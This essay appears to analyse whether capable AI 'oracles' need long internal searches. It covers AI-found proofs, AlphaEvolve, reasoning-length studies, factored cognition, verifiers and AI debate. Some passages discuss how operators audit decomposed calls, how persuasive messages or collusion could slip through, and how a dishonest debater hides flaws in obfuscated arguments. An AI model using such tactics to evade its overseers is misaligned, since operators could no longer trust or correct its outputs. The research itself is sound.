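A long proof, such as the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript, does not necessarily reflect a long search, because the length of a proof depends a lot on what its writer can cite. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. The disproof was 18 pages long. The Lean version has 1.2 million lines, most of which had no part in the discovery. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the Lean version is so long because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the 18-page version cited.

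A short proof can also take a long search. Conjecture 548 in the table is the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points. A tree is a connected network without loops. For example, any network with ten points and 11 links contains every tree with four points.

Astra's proof puts the points in every possible order. It then counts the pairs that consist of an order and a position j such that the first point is linked to the point in position j. If the network has m links, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! such pairs. An argument by induction shows that

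2m(n − 1)! ≤ C + (k − 2)n!,

where C counts the pairs in which the first j points contain a copy of the tree that starts at the first point. If the network doesn't contain the tree, C is zero. Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! then gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so any network with more links must contain the tree.

Adamczewski and Bloom call this proof surprisingly short and elegant. The hard part was thinking of the right thing to count. Mathematicians had missed the proof for more than 60 years. Astra found it in 20 hours, but in only one of three attempts.

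How sequential such a search is may depend on whether the answer needs a new theory or a new combination of known methods. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a claim from the 1970s that every suitable network has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. The model ran 64 agents in parallel for just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The total work may have reached 64 agent-hours, but no chain of reasoning could have lasted longer than an hour.

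Bloom called that proof short and elementary, and traced its main ideas to a 1983 paper. He suspects the crucial step was a small, counterintuitive change to an obvious approach. A person might have tried the obvious version, seen it fail and given up, while the AI kept trying variations. Many such variations can be tested in parallel, because testing one doesn't require the result of another. The AI's instructions may have helped it persist. Scientific American describes a prompt that told the model not to dismiss the problem as unsolved and to work for at least eight hours before giving up.

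Other results also drew on existing ideas. The mathematician Melanie Wood said that the literature already contained ideas very similar to those in the unit distance disproof, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports. Experts also found uncredited recent ideas in two of the most exciting results from August, according to Scientific American. Nobody has made a comparable count for the 722 manuscripts, and making one would be hard. For conjecture 571, Bloom expects that just working out how Astra's proof relates to earlier research will take some time.

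Combining known methods still takes search, since there are far more combinations than anyone could try. But this search may be wide and shallow, like checking pairs of medical findings for a connection nobody has noticed. Solved problems are also a biased sample. Bloom expects that only a small proportion of open problems can be solved with existing theory and patience. Problems that need a new theory may require longer chains of steps, and we can learn little about them from the problems AI has solved so far.

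### Designs that a program can score

In 2025, DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by trial and selection. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a promising program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. A language model reads them and their scores, and proposes changes to the code.
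3. The scoring program runs the new version.
4. The database keeps versions that score well or differ usefully from the rest.

One task was to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs only 48 and works for complex numbers. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the algebra. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

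AlphaEvolve's developers also tested whether its results depended on building on earlier improvements. They ran a version in which the model always started from the original program, and it did clearly worse on both kinds of task they tried. This is good evidence that adaptive search helped, but the chain of changes was not especially long. The program that found the new matrix methods was 15 changes away from the starting program, although a run may generate thousands of candidates. Scoring each candidate takes more sequential steps, because the matrix programs themselves run a long numerical search for a method.

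Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner later used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They found that running more parallel workers gave good results sooner but used more calls to the model in total, the same trade-off as in searching a sorted list.

In AlphaEvolve, the language model only has to suggest the next change. The sequential part of the search runs mostly in an ordinary program outside the model, where an operator can inspect and stop it.

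### Designs that need a laboratory

Biologists can't reliably score a new protein by running a program. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported results for Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise its targets. The researchers chose 52 target proteins for which the public database of protein structures contained no antibody, and specified where on each target the antibody should attach. They made and tested up to 20 designs per target. About 16% of the designs attached to their targets, and half the targets had at least one successful design. The company said that earlier computational methods had succeeded less than 0.1% of the time.

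The laboratory work took one round, so no design depended on another's test result. Chai Discovery disclosed little about how the model works, so we can't calculate its serial depth. But the model builds on networks that learned to predict protein structures without the long physical simulation that might otherwise be needed.

The successes were unevenly spread across targets. If every design had an independent 16% chance of working, 20 designs would include at least one success for about 97% of targets. Only half the targets had a success, so the others must have been harder for the model. Testing more designs at once may not help much with those harder targets, but using results from a first round might.

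Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech, in work also reported in 2025, used several rounds of design and testing to make antibodies from immunised animals attach more strongly to four medically important proteins. In each round, machine-learning models proposed variants, the laboratory tested them, and the researchers retrained the models on the results. After four rounds and more than 1,800 variants, they had, for each protein, antibodies that attached between 3 and 100 times as strongly as the originals.

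Most of the sequential steps we can see in this project were rounds of laboratory testing. There were only four, but each took far longer than a model needs to propose a batch of designs, so a much faster model would have shortened the project very little. Neither company had a medicine at the end of these tests, and clinical trials would add several more rounds, each lasting months or years.

### One long chain or many short ones

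None of these projects compared a sequential search with a parallel one that used the same amount of compute. Researchers have made this comparison on competition mathematics and similar problems, where answers are easy to grade.

Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck (2025) trained a small language model called L1 to write for a requested number of tokens. During training, its reward for each answer was

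r = c − α|n* − n|,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, n* is the requested length, n is the actual length and α sets the penalty for missing the target. The same model could then spend a budget either on one long answer or on several short ones that took a majority vote. For the same number of tokens, the long answer did better.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) lengthened a model's reasoning more crudely. Whenever their model, s1, was about to stop, they added the word "Wait" so that it would continue. This raised its score on a set of competition problems from 50% to 57%, after which the gains levelled off. A majority vote over as many as 64 samples scored lower, but those samples came from the model before its training on reasoning, so the comparison mixes the effect of longer chains with that of training. s1 itself gained more from a parallel tree search, in which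 a second model scored partial answers, than from longer chains.

Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence for parallel sampling. Adding "Wait" to extend a model's reasoning improved accuracy at first, but adding it more times lowered it. Within the same budget, a majority vote over independent answers was up to 20% more accurate than extended reasoning. Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra (2025) got nearly the opposite result with five open-weight models on three tests. With equal compute, chains in which each attempt built on earlier ones beat independent samples in 95.6% of the tested configurations.

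The disagreement probably comes partly from how the researchers made the chains longer. L1 was trained to write at different lengths, while adding "Wait" pushes a model past the point where it would normally stop. A model that has already found the right answer may then replace it with a wrong one. Sharma and Chopra's models could use each new attempt to correct an earlier one.

The difficulty of the question also matters. Charlie Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that easy questions benefited most from sequential revision, while harder ones did best with a mixture of revision and fresh starts, which is not what the second premise would suggest. A model that has nearly solved a problem can fix a small mistake, but if it has chosen the wrong approach, it may do better to start again.

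Repeated fresh attempts also have limits. Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of several 2025 models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Together, the runs solved 57% of the 290 problems, and Epoch AI estimated in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that more runs would not raise this to 70%. If a model has almost no chance of solving a problem in one attempt, a hundred attempts are unlikely to be enough.

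### Why a benefit from longer reasoning proves little

When a model writes for longer, it does more total computation as well as more serial steps. If it then solves more problems, the extra computation may be the reason. Comparisons that use the same total computation rule out this explanation, but two others remain.

Training can make a model better at sequential reasoning than at parallel reasoning, whatever the problem requires. A model that adds a list of numbers in writing will probably keep a running total and get the sum wrong if we cut it short. It needs the long chain only because of this method, since adding the numbers in pairs, in parallel, would take far fewer successive steps.

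Independent samples are also a weak form of parallel search because one sample's results can't guide another. Suppose a maze has 20 two-way forks in a row, and every wrong turning soon leads to a dead end. An attempt only long enough for one walk must guess all 20 turnings correctly, which happens about once in a million tries. A longer attempt can back out of each dead end, so it needs to test at most 40 turnings. In 2025 Parsa Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that a long chain of reasoning can have this kind of exponential advantage when working out which points in a network are connected. They found the same pattern in experiments with language models.

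But finding connections in a network is not an inherently sequential problem. With a map of the maze, a parallel program could use the doubling method that finds the warehouse robot's routes. One long chain works better than a huge number of short guesses on this problem, but a parallel search that shares its results needs only a few rounds.

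## Splitting a question into parts

A program that calls an oracle many times can copy the answer from one call into the question for the next, whereas independent attempts at a maze can't help one another. This suggests a reply to the third premise, which is that a long search has to run inside the oracle. Even if each call does very little, the program can build a deep computation out of thousands of them. In the same way, anyone who knows their times tables can multiply two 50-digit numbers on paper.

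### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. It starts with a person who receives a question, asks a model a smaller question that would help, reads the answer, asks another, and finally answers the original question.

One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption. Construction splits again into finding similar projects, looking up what they cost and estimating how this one differs. Someone then has to combine the answers, which takes value judgements as well as arithmetic, because a cheaper design may leave some districts with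 worse buses.

The model then learns to predict the answer the person reached with its help, without going through the smaller questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a person answering with access to a model M, and describes the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). At first M answers at random, so the person can handle only questions that need no help. Once M has learned to answer those, the person can use them as parts of slightly harder questions, and each successful round adds another level.

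Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small algorithmic tasks, with a fixed program in place of the person. In one task, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 objects and had to find an object's position after up to 63 shuffles. To find its position after 32 shuffles, the program split the question into two parts: where the object would be after 16 shuffles, and where another 16 would take it from there. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting and recombining per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the researchers had written the splitting rules themselves, and they acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real questions.

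In the shuffling task, the second half of the work can't begin until the first half has finished. Christiano and colleagues accepted this because copies of a model can work one after another as well as side by side. Training also discards the tree of questions, which is a bigger difficulty for anyone who wants to keep the search outside the oracle. The finished model answers directly and may use a quite different procedure from the one that produced its training data.

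An operator can avoid this by skipping the training and running the whole tree for every question. The research organisation Ought studied this kind of work under the name "factored cognition", which means solving an intellectual task by dividing it into small parts that people or machines can do without knowing about the rest.

### Trees and chains

Suppose a question splits into ten parts, each part splits into ten more, and so on for six levels. There are a million questions at the bottom. Above them are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 larger questions, each of which takes one call to split and another to combine the answers. The total is

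1,000,000 + 2 × 111,111 = 1,222,222 calls.

The longest path through the tree has only 13 calls: six to split, one to answer a question at the bottom and six to combine. If each call takes ten seconds, one copy of the oracle would need about 141 days for the whole tree, while a million copies could finish in 130 seconds.

Now suppose the task is a chain of a million steps, each of which depends on the one before. We can still give each step its own call, but if each call takes ten seconds, the chain takes about 116 days, no matter how many copies of the oracle there are.

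Splitting is still useful in the second case. Each call does at most one step, so an oracle that can't run a long search internally can take part in one that lasts for months. The chain still limits how fast the answer arrives.

### Guessing the halfway point

A program can sometimes shorten a chain by guessing a state in the middle. To find a route of 1,024 moves from A to B, it guesses the place M that the route reaches after 512 moves, then looks for a route from A to M and one from M to B at the same time. Each half splits in the same way, and after ten levels only single moves are left. Walter Savitch used this idea in 1970 to save memory, and it also reduces the number of rounds. With one call for each split, each single move and each combination, the longest chain has 21 calls instead of 1,024.

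The warehouse robot's planner used a similar method, but it kept a table of routes between every pair of places. Without such a table, the program has to guess each halfway point, and if it tries g candidates for each one, it checks (2g)¹⁰ single moves.

| Candidates for each halfway point | Single moves to check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 2 | about 1 million |
| 5 | 10 billion |
| 1,000 | about 10³³ |

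The method therefore needs a good source of subgoals. A driver going from Madrid to Paris has to get past the Pyrenees, and only a few main roads do that, so a short list of candidates is enough. A learned heuristic could supply such a list even if it could not produce the whole route.

Other chains have no such landmarks. In the small time-lock puzzle, ten squarings lead from 2 to 853, and the number after five squarings is 794. Someone who guessed 794 could give the first five squarings to one helper and the last five to another. Since the divisor is only 1,081, there could even be a separate helper for every possible halfway number. But a real puzzle's divisor has hundreds of digits, which makes guessing hopeless.

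### Trials with people

Ought tested factored cognition on people before language models were good enough to try. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before handing over to someone who hadn't seen the problem. *Solving math problems by relay* reports that the players started 40 problems and solved four, in 48 hours of work altogether.

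One chain of 41 players failed at least partly because an early player wrote a single wrong line of code that no later player found in their ten minutes. A participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. Players made more progress when someone had left them a job they could do without understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

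The trial did not fairly compare relay teams with people working alone. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the teams spent an average of only 72 minutes on each. Ought also noted that the players were inexperienced and might have developed better strategies with practice. Because relay players work one after another, the trial tested how well people hand work over, not whether they can divide a problem among many people working at once.

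In a later trial by Ought (2020), participants judged tree-structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each person saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. When others judged one or two levels of supporting claims, the combined verdicts were better than chance, because some arguments for false claims contained an implausible step. Ought called its analysis exploratory and listed methodological limits. The task also suited splitting, because the arguments were already divided into steps.

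### A million steps without a mistake

Mistakes like the wrong line of code in the relay become more likely as the number of steps grows. If each step is 99.9% reliable and mistakes are independent, the chance that 1,000 steps all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps it is about 0.005%.

Arranging the calls in a tree shortens the longest path but leaves just as many chances for error. At the same reliability, we should expect about 1,222 of the 1,222,222 calls to return wrong answers. How much harm these do depends on how the answers are combined. One wrong number makes a sum wrong, but a poor estimate of the delays on one bus route will hardly affect a choice between two transport systems.

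Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far voting can reduce such errors. They gave a language model the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models working through the puzzle in a single long answer usually went wrong within a few hundred moves. Meyerson and colleagues instead called the model separately for each move, giving it a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position.

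For each move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away any answer that was badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens, because long answers were wrong about 10% of the time and shorter ones roughly 0.1%. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that doesn't write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The program completed the puzzle without a mistake.

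The mathematics of voting explains why such a small lead was enough. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and the chance of getting through s moves is this number to the power s. With p at 99.9%, the results for the 20-disc puzzle are as follows.

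| Lead required | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰ |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The votes on a single move can run in parallel, so voting adds little to the length of the chain. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

These figures hold only if the model's mistakes are independent. When the model worked through the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times. But during the full run, one move took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. If a model consistently gives a particular wrong answer at some step more often than the right one, more votes make that wrong answer more likely to win.

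Voting also works best on very small parts. If a call produces several moves, all of them must be right for its vote to count. With the same lead, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would take about 2.7 times as much compute, and giving it 10,000 would take about 22,000 times as much. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes an intermediate approach that gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the puzzle as a series of subproblems, each several moves long.

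But very small parts make it hard to recover from a mistake. *LEAD* (2026) uses one-move calls as a baseline for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves to swap two rows of n pieces. Each call receives only the current position. This stops earlier confusion from spreading, but it also leaves later calls with no record that would reveal a wrong move.

The million-step run is strong evidence that shallow calls can carry out a long plan, but weak evidence that they can find one, because the researchers put the strategy in every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues themselves say that their experiment tested execution, not insight. The puzzle also doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps. Just before the largest disc moves, the other 19 must all be on the spare peg, so anyone can identify the halfway position and split the puzzle into two smaller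 ones. Repeating this gives a tree about 20 levels deep.

In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues also let models choose how to split a problem, in this case multiplying large numbers. Some model calls proposed ways to split the multiplication into two simpler tasks, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest tasks. The researchers describe the results as promising, but school textbooks already explain how to split a multiplication.

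Proofs are less regular, and systems that work on them rely less on splitting. In 2025, Huang and Yang reached gold-medal level on that year's Olympiad problems with publicly available models. They ran several attempts in parallel. Each attempt had around 20 rounds, with one call to criticise the current proof and another to revise it, for a total of about 40 calls in sequence. A problem could take up to 100 attempts, or 4,000 calls, but no attempt divided the proof among independent calls.

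### Questions that don't split cleanly

Splitting a question well can greatly reduce the search it requires. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* explains that a good split makes a problem's degrees of freedom add instead of multiply. Suppose an engineer can make a bracket in 100 shapes, from 100 alloys, with 100 coatings. There are a million combinations, but if the three choices don't affect one another, 300 tests are enough to find the best of each. If the best alloy depends on the shape, testing them separately may give the wrong answer.

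In 2022 John Wentworth argued that most serious intellectual work is like the second case. He called his essay an uncharitable rant and said that his considered opinions were usually kinder. He argued that companies have strong financial reasons to divide difficult work among specialists but still do it badly. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, yet Wentworth expected an owner who was also a lawyer to write a better contract than the two could together. He thought Ought's relay had failed in the way that experience of real companies would predict. One participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that, in the end, one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

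An engineer who agreed with him gave an example from his own work, in which ten people designed a complicated device. They constantly had to explain things to one another, because the best solution to a laser problem might be a different algorithm, and a chip problem might disappear once someone understood what the customer really wanted. He thought 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, would have made no progress.

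Defenders of factored cognition replied that copies of an AI, unlike employees, don't compete for promotion, and that once researchers have worked out a good way for copies to cooperate, every copy can use it. Wentworth answered that most office workers already mean well. In his view, organisations fail mainly because coordination is hard and gets harder as they grow. Christiano and colleagues had set a lower standard in 2018 for their training method, which only needs a team of copies to do slightly better than one copy alone, even if the team is inefficient.

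Some of the relay's difficulties matter less for present-day models. A person may need ten minutes to read ten pages of notes, while a language model can process them in seconds. A program can therefore include the full problem and a long record of earlier work in every call, which makes it easier to spot a connection between the laser and the algorithm. However, the operator then loses some of the safety that comes from giving each call only part of the problem.

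Wentworth was more hopeful about mathematics, and his argument allows for some work to divide very well, as it does on assembly lines and in markets for standard parts. He argued that a general method for solving hard problems has to split every part of them, and that one part that won't split can be enough to ruin the result. This objection is less serious for an oracle, because its operators can split suitable questions and give up on the rest, though the rest may include some of the most valuable.

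### Choosing the parts

Discovering that the bracket's shape, alloy and coating are independent reduces a million tests to 300, and those that remain are routine. Finding the halfway points on a long route likewise removes most of the search and leaves only routine work. So a critic can reasonably say that splitting a question still requires planning, because the planning consists of choosing the parts.

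This is partly right, but the planning becomes a series of small decisions. The person or program splitting the question about public transport only has to decide what to ask about costs, and can leave the details of construction costs to a later call. They can also read the first answer before choosing the next question, and try another split if the first one fails. That makes the search adaptive and adds calls to the longest path. In the 2018 proposal, people make these choices at first, and the model may take over once it is good enough.

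People could also keep the most important choices for themselves. In the six-level tree, the top three levels contain only 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 questions to split. A small team could write or approve those splits in a few days and leave the other 111,000 to the oracle. This works only if the team can recognise a good split. For a problem that nobody understands, such as finding a new theory, they may not know which parts to ask for.

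### What operators can read

The whole system may plan even if no single call does. Suppose a company asks how it should enter a new market. The calls at the bottom of the tree predict how each competitor would respond to each possible move, and the calls above them keep the moves with the best predicted results. The tree as a whole is a planner by our definition, and as with Yudkowsky's mindless time machine, the danger doesn't depend on the mechanism. Splitting the question responds to the premise that the search must run inside the oracle, but doesn't address the premise that such a search is dangerous.

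Splitting a question gives operators a written record. Every question, answer and hand-over between calls is readable text, and the program can stop between any two calls. A commenter on *solving math problems by relay* described the goal as a system in which each unit works only on the question it receives and all messages are in plain English and visible to the operator. Meyerson and colleagues add that a narrow task limits the information and influence available to each call, and that separate calls have less opportunity to collude in something harmful.

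Reading the whole record would take a person about ten years of full-time work, at one minute for each of the 1,222,222 calls. Reading a random sample of 1,000 calls would almost certainly reveal a fault that affected 1% of all calls, but the sample would have less than a 0.1% chance of including one particular bad call. A program or another model can check the rest, if operators trust it.

Wentworth also worried that a call near the bottom of the tree might return a claim that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument so persuasive that every level repeats it. In a very large tree, messages may reach the top because they are likely to be repeated, even if every call is honest.

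A strict format can keep persuasive messages out of the answers. In the million-step run, each call could return only a move and a position, and the program discarded anything that didn't fit that format. Comparing two transport systems requires answers in ordinary prose, which could easily contain a persuasive message.

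## Checking answers instead of trusting how they were found

A strict format keeps persuasive prose out of an answer, but a well-formed answer can still be wrong. To reject wrong answers, operators need a verifier, a person, program or model that can judge a proposed answer without having to find it. With a good verifier, they can ask the oracle for thousands of quick guesses and keep one that passes. This is still a search, since it generates and scores candidates. But the scoring happens outside the oracle and the guesses can run at the same time, so this method would answer both the second and third premises.

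### Answers that are easy to check

Finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes 23 divisions if you try the prime numbers in order, but confirming it takes one multiplication. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, where confirming the factors takes a split second and finding them is practically impossible. Wei's example, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, is a website like Instagram, whose code may take a team years to write, while anyone can quickly check that it works. A quick check can show that the photos load, but it is harder to tell whether the site leaks passwords.

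NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. There may be no such evidence for a "no". A 20-move solution to a scrambled Rubik's Cube is easy to check, but nobody knows an equally quick way to confirm that no shorter solution exists. Similarly, it is far easier for an engineer to confirm that a new bracket is lighter than the old one than to confirm that it is the lightest possible.

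Formal proofs are the best case. Lean checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician, a tree search or a lucky guess. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended conjecture, because Lean will also accept a valid proof of a mistranslated one.

Proofs in ordinary prose are harder to check. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a method that splits a written solution into pieces, uses one model to flag possible errors in them, and uses another to vote on whether each error is real. Training cut the compute needed to reach a 58% detection rate almost fourfold, but at that rate about two in five faulty solutions would still pass.

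### A hundred steps

Suppose an answer has 100 steps, each building on the last, and an oracle with good intuition gets each step right with probability 0.9. If it writes all 100 steps in one go, the whole answer is right with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 37,650 tries. The operators need about 113,000 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one right answer.

If a task has 100 steps and each attempt at a step has a 90% chance of being right, a user who checks each step before asking for the next needs about 100/0.9 = 111 calls on average. The calls must run in sequence because the oracle can't start step 41 until step 40 has passed. Asking for four candidates at once for every step would take 400 calls and give a 99% chance of finishing in 100 rounds, but adding more candidates couldn't reduce the number of rounds below 100.

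Operators can also check less often. In the table, each call attempts all the steps up to the next check, and the operators repeat the call until it succeeds.

| Steps between checks | Average calls | Average steps of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 10 | 29 | 287 |
| 25 | 56 | 1,393 |
| 50 | 388 | 19,400 |
| 100 | 37,650 | 3.8 million |

A single extra check at the halfway point cuts the work by a factor of almost 200. Without intermediate checks, the number of tries grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and a 200-step chain would take about 1.4 billion. Checking only finished answers is therefore an impractical substitute for serial depth. Checking each step takes far fewer tries, but the steps must still run in sequence, now in the outer loop.

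It also requires steps that someone can judge in isolation. In many searches, a step can be valid without bringing the search closer to an answer. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will help prove the theorem. To judge whether it will help, the outer loop needs something like the estimate h in A* search, and such estimates are often wrong.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

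Suppose one answer in 1,000 is good, and the verifier accepts every good answer and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it accepts 100 good ones and 999 bad ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are good.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer if the operator picks at random from the accepted ones. Let p be the share of answers that are right, τ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then a = τp is the chance that an answer is both right and accepted, s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all, and after N independent samples the chance of success is

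S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and S approaches a/s, which is 9% in the example. A set of 5,000 samples almost certainly contains a right answer, but the operator still has only a 9% chance of picking one. To raise this to 90%, they would need a verifier that passes at most about one in 9,000 bad answers.

The verifier makes the 100-step answer far more reliable if the operators use it on every step rather than only on the finished answer. If it checks only finished answers and passes 1% of the wrong ones, about one accepted answer in 380 is right. If it checks every step with the same error rate, an accepted step is right with probability 0.9/0.901, and about 89% of the finished answers are right.

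If two verifiers each passed 1% of bad answers and their mistakes were independent, both would pass the same bad answer only 0.01% of the time. In practice they often make the same mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight AI judges. Adding judges and taking a majority vote can make matters worse. Iyengar proves that, with many samples, this happens exactly when voting multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

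Another data set shows that a model can find the right answer far more often than a vote selects it. When the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct made many attempts at a set of mathematics problems, at least one attempt was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the source of those samples, reports many problems for which the model finds the right answer only rarely, so a vote selects a more common wrong answer.

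Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, are stricter than a vote but still miss errors. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests, so no amount of resampling could make them match a sufficiently strong model's first attempt. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

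An answer that passes a check is more likely to be wrong when the question is harder, because right answers are rarer and wrongly accepted ones make up more of the passes. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to re-mark mathematics answers that had passed an automatic verifier. The experts found that 28% of the passing answers were wrong when the model had needed two attempts to get a pass, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. AI judges that re-marked the same answers found no more than about half of these errors.

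### Debate

Some answers are too long or too difficult for the available judge to check. For these, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a contest in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, such as a person, decides who is right. They hoped that each side would expose the other's errors, leaving the judge only a small point to settle at the end.

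A board game shows why this could let the judge settle questions it couldn't work out alone. Suppose a game lasts 20 moves, with ten options at each, and we want to know whether the first player can force a win. There are 10²⁰ possible games, but if two perfect players play just one, a spectator who knows only the rules can tell the answer from who wins.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe this using complexity classes, with a polynomial-time program as the judge. Alone, the judge can decide questions in P. Given one answer with its evidence, it can decide questions in NP. If it judges a debate between perfect debaters over a polynomial number of rounds, it can decide any question in PSPACE. Bylander proved that classical planning is PSPACE-complete.

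The judge needs to read only a small part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a format called cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step he claims is wrong. The judge looks only at that step. For a circuit of m gates, this means reading at most log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

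In the small time-lock puzzle, Alice would write out all ten remainders. If she changed the fifth from 794 to 784, Bob would point to it, and the judge would only have to square 676 and divide by 1,081. The debaters still have to do the squarings in order, but the judge's part is short no matter how long the chain is.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Cross-examination works only if Bob can find the wrong step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported trials in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake.

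Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime but have not been able to factor. The dishonest debater claims it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones, which could also be long and depend on every step.

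Random checks would rarely find the one flawed step, just as they would rarely find one bad call in a large tree. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may verify only arguments that are small compared with the computing used in training, or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes.

The problem is especially relevant to answers from learned heuristics. A physicist may be rightly confident from long experience but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems, whose reasoning may be short while the version people can judge is too long to produce. An oracle that recognises a good answer at once may therefore be harder to check by debate than one that worked it out in steps.

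Researchers have tried several remedies. In 2023, Anthropic, an AI company, considered letting debates end undecided, so that a judge needn't choose when neither side has made a clear case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with polynomially many steps even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large change to a program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

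*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate method meant to avoid that problem. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and must say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

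Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime because it has no factor in any of ten ranges that together reach its square root. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't find the factor either, so she will probably pick a true claim, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that range into ten, the error shrinks to about one point. Her reward depends on the size of Bob's errors, so she gains little from hiding the flaw.

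The protocol guarantees that a dishonest Alice can't win on average against a Bob who uses only moderately more computing than she does, as long as each split produces few claims. The bound on Bob's computing contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q claims, which is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten. The protocol also guarantees that an honest Alice can win if she can answer every smaller claim herself and her argument is stable.

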